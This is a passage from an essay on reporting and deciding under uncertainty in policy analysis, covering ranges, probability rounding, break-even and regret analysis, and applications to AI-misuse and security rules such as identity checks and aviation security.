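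He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts, adding more doubtful ones step by step, and reporting how the conclusion changes. He and a colleague did this in a study of whether confinement made young offenders in Utah more or less likely to reoffend. With no assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. Assuming that judges chose whichever sentence they expected to work best, the study found that confinement increased reoffending, but assuming that they confined only the offenders they considered most dangerous, it found that confinement reduced it.

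The same method works for the identity rule, with the low and high values from earlier:

| Assumption added | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Coverage is 60% to 95%, and the rule causes no extra attacks | 0% to 95% |
| Compliance is 70% to 95% | 0% to 90% |
| Efficacy is 20% to 80% | 0% to 72% |
| Displacement is 10% to 50% | 4% to 65% |
| The four parts are independent, with triangular distributions | 13% to 36% |

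The last row narrows the range more than any other row, partly because it leaves out the most extreme tenth of the draws. It is also the assumption readers are least likely to notice. The analyst can rule out an effect of zero only by assuming that at least half of the criminals the checks stop won't find another way in.

British government departments have to state lower and upper limits for the costs and benefits of proposed laws, along with a central estimate, and Parliament still passes laws. But people who work with politicians often tell Manski that giving politicians ranges is hopeless. He repeats a story in which President Johnson told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number," though the story may be untrue.

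Manski (2026) also objects to describing effects without numbers. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, he criticises a report by the American National Academies for describing the harm from climate change without estimating its size and for leaving out the cost of cutting emissions. Readers can learn from the report that emissions are harmful, but not whether a strict regulation would be better than a mild one. He also argues against averaging the forecasts of different climate models into one, because this hides the spread between them, which shows how much scientists don't know.

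### How many digits are worth keeping

Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions in probability carry information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error. A forecast of 60% gets 0.16 if the event happens, because it was 0.4 away from certainty, and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then sorted the forecasts into a few equal categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and scored them again. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a longer list of phrases such as "very likely". The table shows how much the average error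 grew:

| Number of categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven | 2% | 0.5% | 40% |

The figures for superforecasters look dramatic partly because their errors were already small. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, makes that error about 13 times as large, but still only 0.005.

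For most people, using two or three categories lost a lot of information, while using seven lost very little. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This is good evidence against using only "high, medium or low", but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 27% from 28%.

Suppose judged policy effects are typically wrong by 7 percentage points, which is how much individual draws typically differed from the average in the simulation with independent parts. For policies whose effects are spread over the whole scale from 0% to 100%, rounding every figure to the nearest 5 points increases the typical error from 7 points to 7.1. Rounding to the nearest 10 increases it to 7.6, and sorting the policies into low, medium and high increases it to almost 12. Replacing "27%" with "about 25%" therefore loses very little information, but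 replacing it with "medium" loses much more.

But 7 points is also a judgment, and we can't use the tournament to check whether it is right. The tournament's forecasters learned the answers. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, and no question ran for several years. An hour of training in probability helped forecasters make finer distinctions, and so did working in a team. The organisers identified the superforecasters by their scores. When nobody observes an effect, we can't identify the people who are good at judging it, and they can't learn from their mistakes. We can't even run the rounding test, because there is no true value to show whether 27% was closer than 25%.

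Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that coarse categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. The same may be true of the parts of a policy's effect that someone can check. An expert who has repeatedly predicted how many test customers get past an identity check can justifiably say 85% instead of "most".

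### Five ways to report the same judgments

Suppose three experts judge that a policy would cut losses by 5%, 30% and 80%, as in the earlier example. An analyst could report this in several ways:

| Format | What the minister reads | What she can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | "38%" | That none of the experts believes it |
| Range | "5% to 80%" | Whether the experts disagree or are all unsure |
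| Separate answers | "5%, 30% and 80%", with reasons | Which expert to believe |
| Range with a grade | "5% to 80%, little evidence, little agreement" | What the disagreement is about |
| Rating | "Two of the three consider it effective" | How large an effect they have in mind |

Separate answers are the most informative when there are only a few experts, because the minister can see what they disagree about. With 50 experts, she would need a chart. The right format also depends on the evidence. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a scheme in which analysts give a full probability distribution if they can defend one, a pair of limits if they can't, and rougher estimates if the evidence is too weak for limits. It also warns that a long list of every possible uncertainty doesn't help policymakers much.

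The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has one scale for how likely something is and a separate one for confidence. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel. A separate confidence grade is useful for policy effects because a range of 13% to 36% could come from an experiment with hired testers or from three people's guesses. The guesses ought to produce a wider range but often don't, and the minister can see from a low confidence grade not to rely on the limits.

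The two scales are easy to confuse. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so high confidence doesn't mean high probability. Friedman and colleagues found the two mixed up in an American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Russia's president wanted to help Donald Trump win and a third had "moderate confidence", which could mean that the third thought this less likely or thought the evidence was weaker. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes similar complaints about the IPCC, whose authors applied the scales inconsistently in one of its major reports. An analyst can avoid most of the confusion by giving the effect in numbers and the grade in words, with a short reason.

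### What a rating can and can't do

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For disruption of critical sectors, which includes cyberattacks, 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% agreed that checking customers' identities would be.

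The percentages are shares of experts, not of attacks prevented, so they don't show that incident reports reduce the risk one and a half times as much as identity checks do. The agreement scale also doesn't separate the size of an effect from an expert's confidence that there is one. An expert who is certain that incident reports would reduce the risk by 3% might "strongly agree" that they are effective. If she thinks identity checks are equally likely to reduce it by 60% or do nothing, she might only "somewhat agree" that they are effective, although the average reduction is 30%, ten times as large.

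The researchers also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This sensibly kept the focus on the measures themselves, but it set compliance close to 100%. The 62% therefore doesn't show how experts would rate the identity rule under a real government's enforcement. Only a quarter of the 303 experts the researchers contacted took part, and people from industry, who might have known most about the practical problems, were underrepresented.

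The minister also can't weigh a rating against a cost. Identity checks that cost $20 million a year are worth having if they cut losses of $100 million by 27%, but not if they cut them by 13%, and "62% of experts agree" is consistent with both. She can't use the rating to work out whether two measures together would do more than one, and no later event could prove the rating wrong.

Ratings are still a good way to shorten a list. With 27 measures and four risks, each expert had to make 108 judgments, and asking for a best guess and a range for each would have exhausted them. The experts also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two thirds included independent audits of models before release. An analyst could use such results to pick five or six measures, then ask experts to estimate numerical effects for those.

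### Rewriting "27%"

An honest statement of the identity rule's effect, written for the minister, might read:

> Compared with having no rule, the identity rule would probably prevent about a quarter of criminals' AI-assisted attempts to break into companies in 2028, but the figure could be as low as 5% or as high as 50%. The evidence is weak, and nobody has measured the effect. An expert on identity fraud judged how many criminals a well-run check would stop, and the department's analysts chose the other values. The analysts assumed that at most half of the criminals stopped by the check would find another way to attack. If a free model becomes just as good as the ones the rule covers, the effect could fall below 5%. If the rule mainly stops amateurs, losses will fall by only about half as much as attempts. A trial with hired testers would reduce the uncertainty most.

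"About a quarter" covers both the 27% and the simulation's average of 24%, since the difference is too small to matter to a minister. The limits come from the simulation in which all four parts turn out well or badly together, because the analysts have no grounds for assuming that the parts are independent. That simulation gave a range of 8% to 50%, and the lower limit is rounded down to 5% because rounding it up to 10% would have narrowed the range. The exact values and the formula belong in an appendix, where another analyst can change them and repeat the calculation.

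Officials sometimes fear that admitting so much doubt will reduce the public's trust in them. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, acknowledges some evidence that it can, but also evidence that openness about uncertainty can increase confidence.

A bigger danger is that the uncertainty gets dropped before the figure reaches the public. After researchers modelled the effects of a minimum price for alcohol, supporters of the policy in Scotland quoted the number of lives it would save as if it were settled. An academic interviewed for *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* didn't expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted them at least to mention that the figure came from a model. The minister will shorten the statement about the identity rule too, so the analyst should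 write the short version herself: "about a quarter, but it could be a twentieth or a half, because nobody has tested it."

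## Choosing a policy when its effect cannot be pinned down

A minister may read that a rule would prevent about a quarter of attacks, but perhaps only a twentieth or as many as half. She still has to accept or reject the rule. She can often choose well without a better estimate, because the same decision would be right for many different sizes of effect.

### Asking whether the effect is big enough

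Break-even analysis starts from a policy's cost and works back to the effect it needs. The security rule from the first example costs companies $15 million a year, and the expected loss without it is $100 million. The rule pays for itself if it cuts losses by at least

cost / baseline loss = 15 / 100 = 15%.

This is the break-even value. Experts no longer have to decide whether the rule cuts losses by 18% or 24%, only whether it cuts them by more than 15%. If all of their ranges lie above 15%, or all below it, the argument is over. (Jones's condition for spending nothing on AI safety is a break-even value of the same kind.)

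The question is harder when 15% lies inside the range, as it does if an honest range for the security rule is 0% to 50%. Suppose the experts see a 60% chance that the rule cuts losses by 16% and a 40% chance that it does nothing. Its effect will probably exceed 15%, but its average effect is only 9.6%, an expected net loss of $5.4 million a year. A rule with a 70% chance of cutting losses by 5% and a 30% chance of cutting them by 60% will probably fall short of 15%, yet its average effect is 21.5%. A government that wants the best average result should therefore ask whether the average effect exceeds 15%, rather than whether the effect will probably exceed it. It should also collect the experts' ranges before mentioning the 15%, or they will anchor on it.

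An analyst can narrow the question to a single part of the effect. If the identity rule costs $20 million a year, it has to cut losses by 20% to break even. With the central values for coverage, compliance and displacement, a well-run check must then stop at least 37% of the criminals who face it. It is much easier for an expert on identity fraud to judge whether a check can do this than to judge how the rule would affect losses across the economy.

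### A rule about passports

Analysts have used this method on American homeland security rules because nobody can measure how many terrorist attacks a rule prevents. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applies it to a plan to require American citizens to show a passport or similar document when entering the country by land from Canada or Mexico. The government's preferred version would cost about $360 million a year, including the value of trips that people would no longer take.

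For the baseline, they used an insurance industry model of thousands of possible attacks, with probabilities based on expert judgment. In that model, expected losses from terrorism in the United States were $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value placed on deaths and injuries. The document rule would therefore have to cut the country's total terrorism losses by 7% to 13%.

The obvious objection is that a break-even value is as uncertain as the baseline used to calculate it. If losses without the security rule are $50 million instead of $100 million, a rule that costs $15 million has to cut them by 30% instead of 15% to break even. An expert who is sure that the rule cuts losses by 20% would then have to oppose a rule she had supported, even though her view of its effect hasn't changed.

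For the document rule, LaTourrette and Willis halved and doubled the standard risk and tried several ways of valuing casualties. The table shows the break-even values for three of those ways:

| Value of casualties | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Twice the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 9% |
| $3 million per death, small sums for most injuries | 26% | 13% | 7% |
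| $6 million per death, injuries valued by lost quality of life | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |

The highest value is ten times the lowest. Most economists would consider the first row too high because it ignores pain and suffering. The baseline also leaves out indirect economic losses and attacks on government buildings, which raises every figure in the table, but the cost leaves out lost trade with Canada and Mexico, which lowers every figure.

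For the worst AI risks, the spread is much larger. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts for a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. Suppose such an outbreak costs $1 trillion and a policy costs $1 billion a year. At 1%, the policy has to cut the risk by a tenth to break even. At 0.005%, the expected loss is only $50 million a year, so even a policy that eliminated the risk would cost 20 times what it saved. Break-even analysis can't settle this dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about the baseline risk and may agree about the policy's effect.

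How an analyst expresses the break-even value can also sway the debate. LaTourrette and Willis calculated that the document rule would be worth its cost if it prevented one average nuclear detonation every 100 years, or one of the most destructive kind every 1,400 years. These figures leave out how likely such an attack is, so they can make the target sound easier than cutting all terrorism losses by a tenth. The rule can't prevent an attack in 1,400 years if none would have occurred without it. LaTourrette and Willis prefer the percentage for a rule like this, which isn't aimed at one type of attack, and they caution that break-even analysis shows what a rule needs to achieve but doesn't predict what it will achieve.

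### Solving for the number of attacks

The same equation can give the break-even baseline if someone supplies the effect. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated this baseline for measures meant to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a building, as on 11 September 2001. They put the loss from such an attack at $50 billion, near the middle of a rough range of $10 billion to $100 billion.

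One measure is a light barrier that the crew puts up whenever the cockpit door opens during a flight. Barriers for all American airliners would cost $13.5 million a year, and Stewart and Mueller judge that they would stop an extra 5% of attacks. The barriers are worth their cost if the yearly chance of an attack is at least

13.5 million / (50 billion × 0.05) = 0.5%,

or one attack in 200 years. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel among the passengers, cost $1.2 billion a year and stop an extra 1%, so they would need 2.4 attacks a year. Even if both the loss and the effect were twice as large, they would need more than one attack every two years. Here the method works well. The effects are guesses, but the two break-even rates differ by a factor of more than 400, and no plausible correction to the guesses would close that gap.

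The 5% is another case where absolute and relative reductions are easy to confuse. Stewart and Mueller assume that other security measures already stop about 93 of every 100 attempts, and that the barrier would stop three quarters of the remaining seven, or about five more. Their attack rates must therefore count every attempt that would succeed if there were no security. But they call these "otherwise successful" attacks, which many readers will take to mean attacks that would get past everything else. The barrier stops 75% of those attacks and air marshals stop 10%, so the break-even rates become one attack in about 2,800 years for the barrier and one in about four years for air marshals. Air marshals still look like poor value, but that rate is far lower than more than two attacks a year.

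Rounding also affects the break-even rate. The paper's best estimate for air marshals is 0.6%, rounded to 1% for the calculation. With 0.6%, the rate would be four attacks a year.

A government may also want to be fairly sure that a measure is worthwhile, which is a stricter test than whether it is worthwhile on average. In a study of full-body scanners at airports, Stewart and Mueller used ranges instead of single values for the loss from an attack and the risk reduction. On average, the scanners were worth their cost if there was at least about one attack every two years. For 90% certainty that they were worth it, there had to be 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year.

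### When one policy is better everywhere

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every plausible value of the unknowns and better for some. People can then choose it over the other without agreeing on what those values are.

Stewart and Mueller's paper contains a good example. Besides air marshals, the government was paying $22 million a year for a programme that lets trained pilots carry guns. Stewart and Mueller suggest cutting the air marshals' budget by three quarters, doubling the pilots' and adding the barriers. Applying their assumptions to both packages gives:

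| | Yearly cost | Extra attacks stopped per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Air marshals and armed pilots at existing budgets | $1,222 million | 2.2 |
| Fewer air marshals, more armed pilots, barriers | $358 million | 5.8 |

The second package costs less and stops more attacks, so it is better whether hijackers try every month or once in a thousand years, and whether an attack costs $10 billion or $100 billion. It would remain better even if the judged effects were far off, because it is worse only if the barriers and the larger budget for armed pilots both fail. If the barriers were useless, the extra armed pilots would more than make up for the missing air marshals. If the larger budget produced no extra pilots, the barriers would need to stop only about 8% of the attackers who reached them.

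One policy can be clearly better than another even when their ranges are nearly identical. The identity rule's effect runs from 4%, when every part takes its worst value, to 65%, when every part takes its best. A version with fines that guaranteed 95% compliance at no extra cost would have a range of 6% to 65%, but it would be at least as good as the original for every combination of the other parts. An analyst should therefore compare policies draw by draw, under the same conditions, and report how often each one does better.

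One policy rarely dominates another that works in a different way, because the more expensive one usually does more good if things go well. When neither dominates, the government needs some rule for trading off good and bad outcomes.

### Two policies and four answers

Suppose a government will adopt either the security rule or a reporting rule, under which companies warn one another about attacks. The security rule costs $15 million a year and cuts losses by 0%, 20% or 50%. The reporting rule costs $2 million and cuts them by 5%, 10% or 15%. The same conditions make both effects low, middling or high. With a baseline loss of $100 million, the net benefits in millions of dollars are:

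| | Low | Middle | High | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security rule | −15 | 5 | 35 | 8.3 | −15 | 18 |
| Reporting rule | 3 | 8 | 13 | 8.0 | 3 | 22 |

Regret is the difference between what the chosen policy achieves and what the better policy would have achieved under the same conditions. If the effects turn out low, a government that chose the security rule loses $15 million when it could have gained $3 million, so its regret is $18 million.

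Four methods of choosing, applied to the same estimates, split evenly between the two policies. The reporting rule is better on the middle values alone, while the security rule is slightly better on the average, with equal weight on the three cases. The worst-case method, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, favours the reporting rule. The least-regret method favours the security rule, because missing a $35 million benefit would be worse than losing the $15 million.

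Equal weights are also a judgment. Suppose the experts consider the low and middle cases equally likely but can't agree on the chance of the high case. The security rule then has the better average only if that chance is at least 32%. If the experts will say only that it is between 10% and 50%, a government can use that range without making them pick a single probability, by applying the worst-case rule to the averages. The lowest average is a loss of $1 million for the security rule and a gain of about $6 million for the reporting rule, so the government chooses the reporting rule. Applying the least-regret rule to the averages also leads to the reporting rule, although it led to the security rule in the table.

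### How one number can decide

Worst-case rules depend entirely on the most extreme value that anyone puts in the table. Suppose one expert out of 20 thinks the reporting rule could raise losses by 20%, because criminals would read the warnings. The reporting rule's worst case becomes a loss of $22 million, and the worst-case rule switches to the security rule, whatever the other 19 experts think.

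Least regret is just as sensitive to the upper end of the range. It chooses the security rule only because that rule might cut losses by 50%. If the upper limit were below 46%, it would choose the reporting rule. Few experts could defend an upper limit of 50% over one of 45%, and the 50% was probably just a round number. A government that uses these decision rules avoids stating a probability for each case, but setting the limits requires a judgment that matters at least as much.

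Least regret also has the stranger problem that adding a policy the government rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a third policy, which targets downloadable AI models and works best when the other two work badly. Its net benefits are $12 million, $4 million and zero. The security rule's largest regret rises to $27 million, the reporting rule's stays at $22 million, and the new policy's is $35 million, so the government switches from the security rule to the reporting rule. A lobbyist could use this to defeat a policy by proposing another one.

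Planning for the worst case can mean doing nothing about AI risk when a policy's effect is uncertain, even though it favours action when only the size of the risk is uncertain. Lashkari, discussing Jones's model of spending on AI risk, raises the idea of a worst-case rule over a set of possible probabilities of catastrophe. If only the baseline risk in Jones's equation is uncertain, between 0% and 2%, a country following the rule would plan for 2% and spend 23.2% of GDP a year. But Jones's ranges also allow for the possibility that spending can't reduce the risk at all. In the worst case, the risk then stays at 2% however much the country spends, so the rule favours spending nothing.

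These rules are most defensible when nobody could recover from the worst outcome. LaTourrette and Willis argue that averages can mislead in such cases, and that capping the largest possible loss may be justified even if the average benefit is smaller than the cost. But governments can absorb ordinary losses, and Stewart and Mueller note that this is why governments normally go by the average. For the two rules above, with at most a few tens of millions of dollars at stake, the average seems the right measure, and by that measure the choice hardly matters.

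### Looking for the ways a policy fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which leaves judgments about probability until the end. An analyst runs the model with a candidate policy under many combinations of assumptions and marks the runs in which the policy fails. She then looks for a simple description of the failures and asks whether changing the policy would prevent them. Finally, the experts judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

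If the identity rule costs $20 million, it fails when it cuts losses by less than 20%. Each of its four parts has a low, a central and a high value, which makes 81 combinations, and the rule fails in 37 of them. In 27 of those, the check stops only 20% of criminals, and the rule fails whatever the values of the other parts. In seven more, the check stops 50% of criminals, but half of those stopped find another route. The other three combine the lowest coverage with the lowest compliance.

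The rule's two main weaknesses are that its check is easy to fool and that criminals can easily avoid it by using downloadable models. Knowing this is more useful to a minister than "24%, with a range of 13% to 36%", because she can address both weaknesses. She could require a stronger check, or add a second rule that makes downloadable models less useful to criminals. The analyst would then run the 81 combinations again.

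The rule fails in 37 of 81 combinations, but this 46% share is not the probability that it will fail, because the combinations aren't equally likely and another analyst could change the share by adding more low values. Like a sensitivity analysis, the search covers only the supplied ranges. It misses, for example, displacement of 90%, at which the rule would fail in every combination.

An analyst also has to define failure, and the definition need not involve cost. Touzet and colleagues outline a framework in which AI developers model their risks and regulators compare the results with limits that society has set in advance. If the limit for the running example were $85 million of expected losses a year, a policy that cut the $100 million by less than 15% would fail. With such a limit, the regulator would not have to weigh costs against benefits in every case. But Touzet and colleagues leave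 the choice of limit to policymakers, and the test still depends on the baseline.

### When it pays to find out

A government can also postpone the choice and pay for better evidence, but this is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. If the identity rule cost $3 million a year, even its lowest estimated effect, 4%, would justify the cost. The government should then adopt the rule and skip the trial, even though uncertainty about efficacy causes about 70% of the spread in the rule's estimated effect.

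The choice between the security rule and the reporting rule is different. With equal chances of the three cases, the best the government can do without more evidence is an average gain of $8.3 million a year. If a perfect trial revealed which case was true, it would choose the reporting rule in the low and middle cases and the security rule in the high case. The average gain would be

(3 + 8 + 35) / 3 = $15.3 million.

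The trial is therefore worth up to $7 million for each year the decision lasts, a figure analysts call the value of perfect information. A real trial is worth less. For example, one that showed only whether the effects were low, without separating middle from high, would be worth $6 million a year.

Waiting for results costs little in this example. The government can adopt the reporting rule during a one-year trial and give up only $0.3 million on average, because the two policies' averages are so close. The trial still has a high value because the policies differ so much in each separate case.

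Some trials cannot give such an answer. Counting successful attacks before and after would take decades, so evaluators have to measure something that happens more often, such as how many hired testers get past a check. Pilots are also prone to displacement, where criminals stopped at one company move to another. Suppose half of AI companies introduce identity checks and the other half don't, and criminals make 100 attempts through each half. The checks stop 50 attempts, and criminals make 40 of those through the other companies instead. An evaluator who compares the two groups finds 50 attempts against 140 and reports a reduction of 64%, but the total has fallen only from 200 to 190, or 5%. Neither figure is the effect of a national rule, under which criminals could no longer switch to companies without checks but could still switch to downloadable models.

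Staged adoption is often a better compromise. The government could apply the rule to the largest companies first and hire people to test those companies' checks. It should state in the law, in advance, which results would lead it to extend, change or repeal the rule, because officials who have just built an inspectorate are unlikely to conclude that it was a mistake.

Delay is much more expensive when the harm is catastrophic. If a policy would cut a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 30%, each year of waiting costs $300 million in expected losses, minus what the policy would have cost that year. Some choices also can't be undone. A government can lift a ban on releasing a model's files, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to restrict first and study afterwards. But some evidence about AI's dangers appears only as people use it. Lashkari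 points out that information about a likely disaster emerges while decisions about adopting AI are still being made, which a model with a single decision, like Jones's, leaves out.

### What governments ask of their own analysts

The White House's budget office issues Circular A-4, which sets out how US agencies should analyse proposed rules. The office issued a new version in 2023 but withdrew it in early 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026) also reports the withdrawal in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

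When agencies can't express benefits in money and those benefits are likely to be important, the 2003 text calls for a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the question this analysis should answer: "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule is no longer worth its cost? An agency can also ask how large the unmeasured costs would have to be before the rule is no longer worthwhile.

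Agencies answer this question with very different amounts of detail. In November 2024, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed requiring railways, pipelines and other operators to protect their computer systems better, at a cost of about $308 million a year. TSA summarized its break-even analysis by saying that preventing a few significant incidents, or a single very damaging one, would cover the cost. Readers still have to judge how often such incidents would happen and what share the rule would stop. The cost is uncertain too. TSA first assumed that no company was already doing what the rule required. When it assumed that some were, the estimated cost fell by 25% for pipelines and 38% for public transport and passenger railways, which would also lower the break-even value.

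The US Coast Guard issued a similar rule for ships and ports in January 2025. GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule*, by Congress's auditors, puts the cost at about $139 million a year and notes that the Coast Guard described the benefits only in words, such as a lower probability of a cyber incident. A rough break-even value is easy to work out from a 2017 cyberattack that cost one global shipping company nearly $300 million. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss about every two years. People in the industry could have debated whether that was realistic.

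A break-even analysis can present uncertainty openly without containing any evidence that a rule works. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that scores regulatory analyses, reviewed the analysis for one of TSA's proposed rules. It gave the analysis 4 out of 5 for its treatment of uncertainty, citing break-even calculations for four attack scenarios, but 0 out of 5 for empirical evidence that the rule would achieve its aims.

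The European Union has not put a number on how much its main AI law, the AI Act, reduces risk. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated companies' compliance costs but described the reduction in harm only in words. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment, which postpones the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, without a full impact assessment. A postponement also has a break-even value, which is the amount of extra harm during the delay that would cancel out companies' savings.
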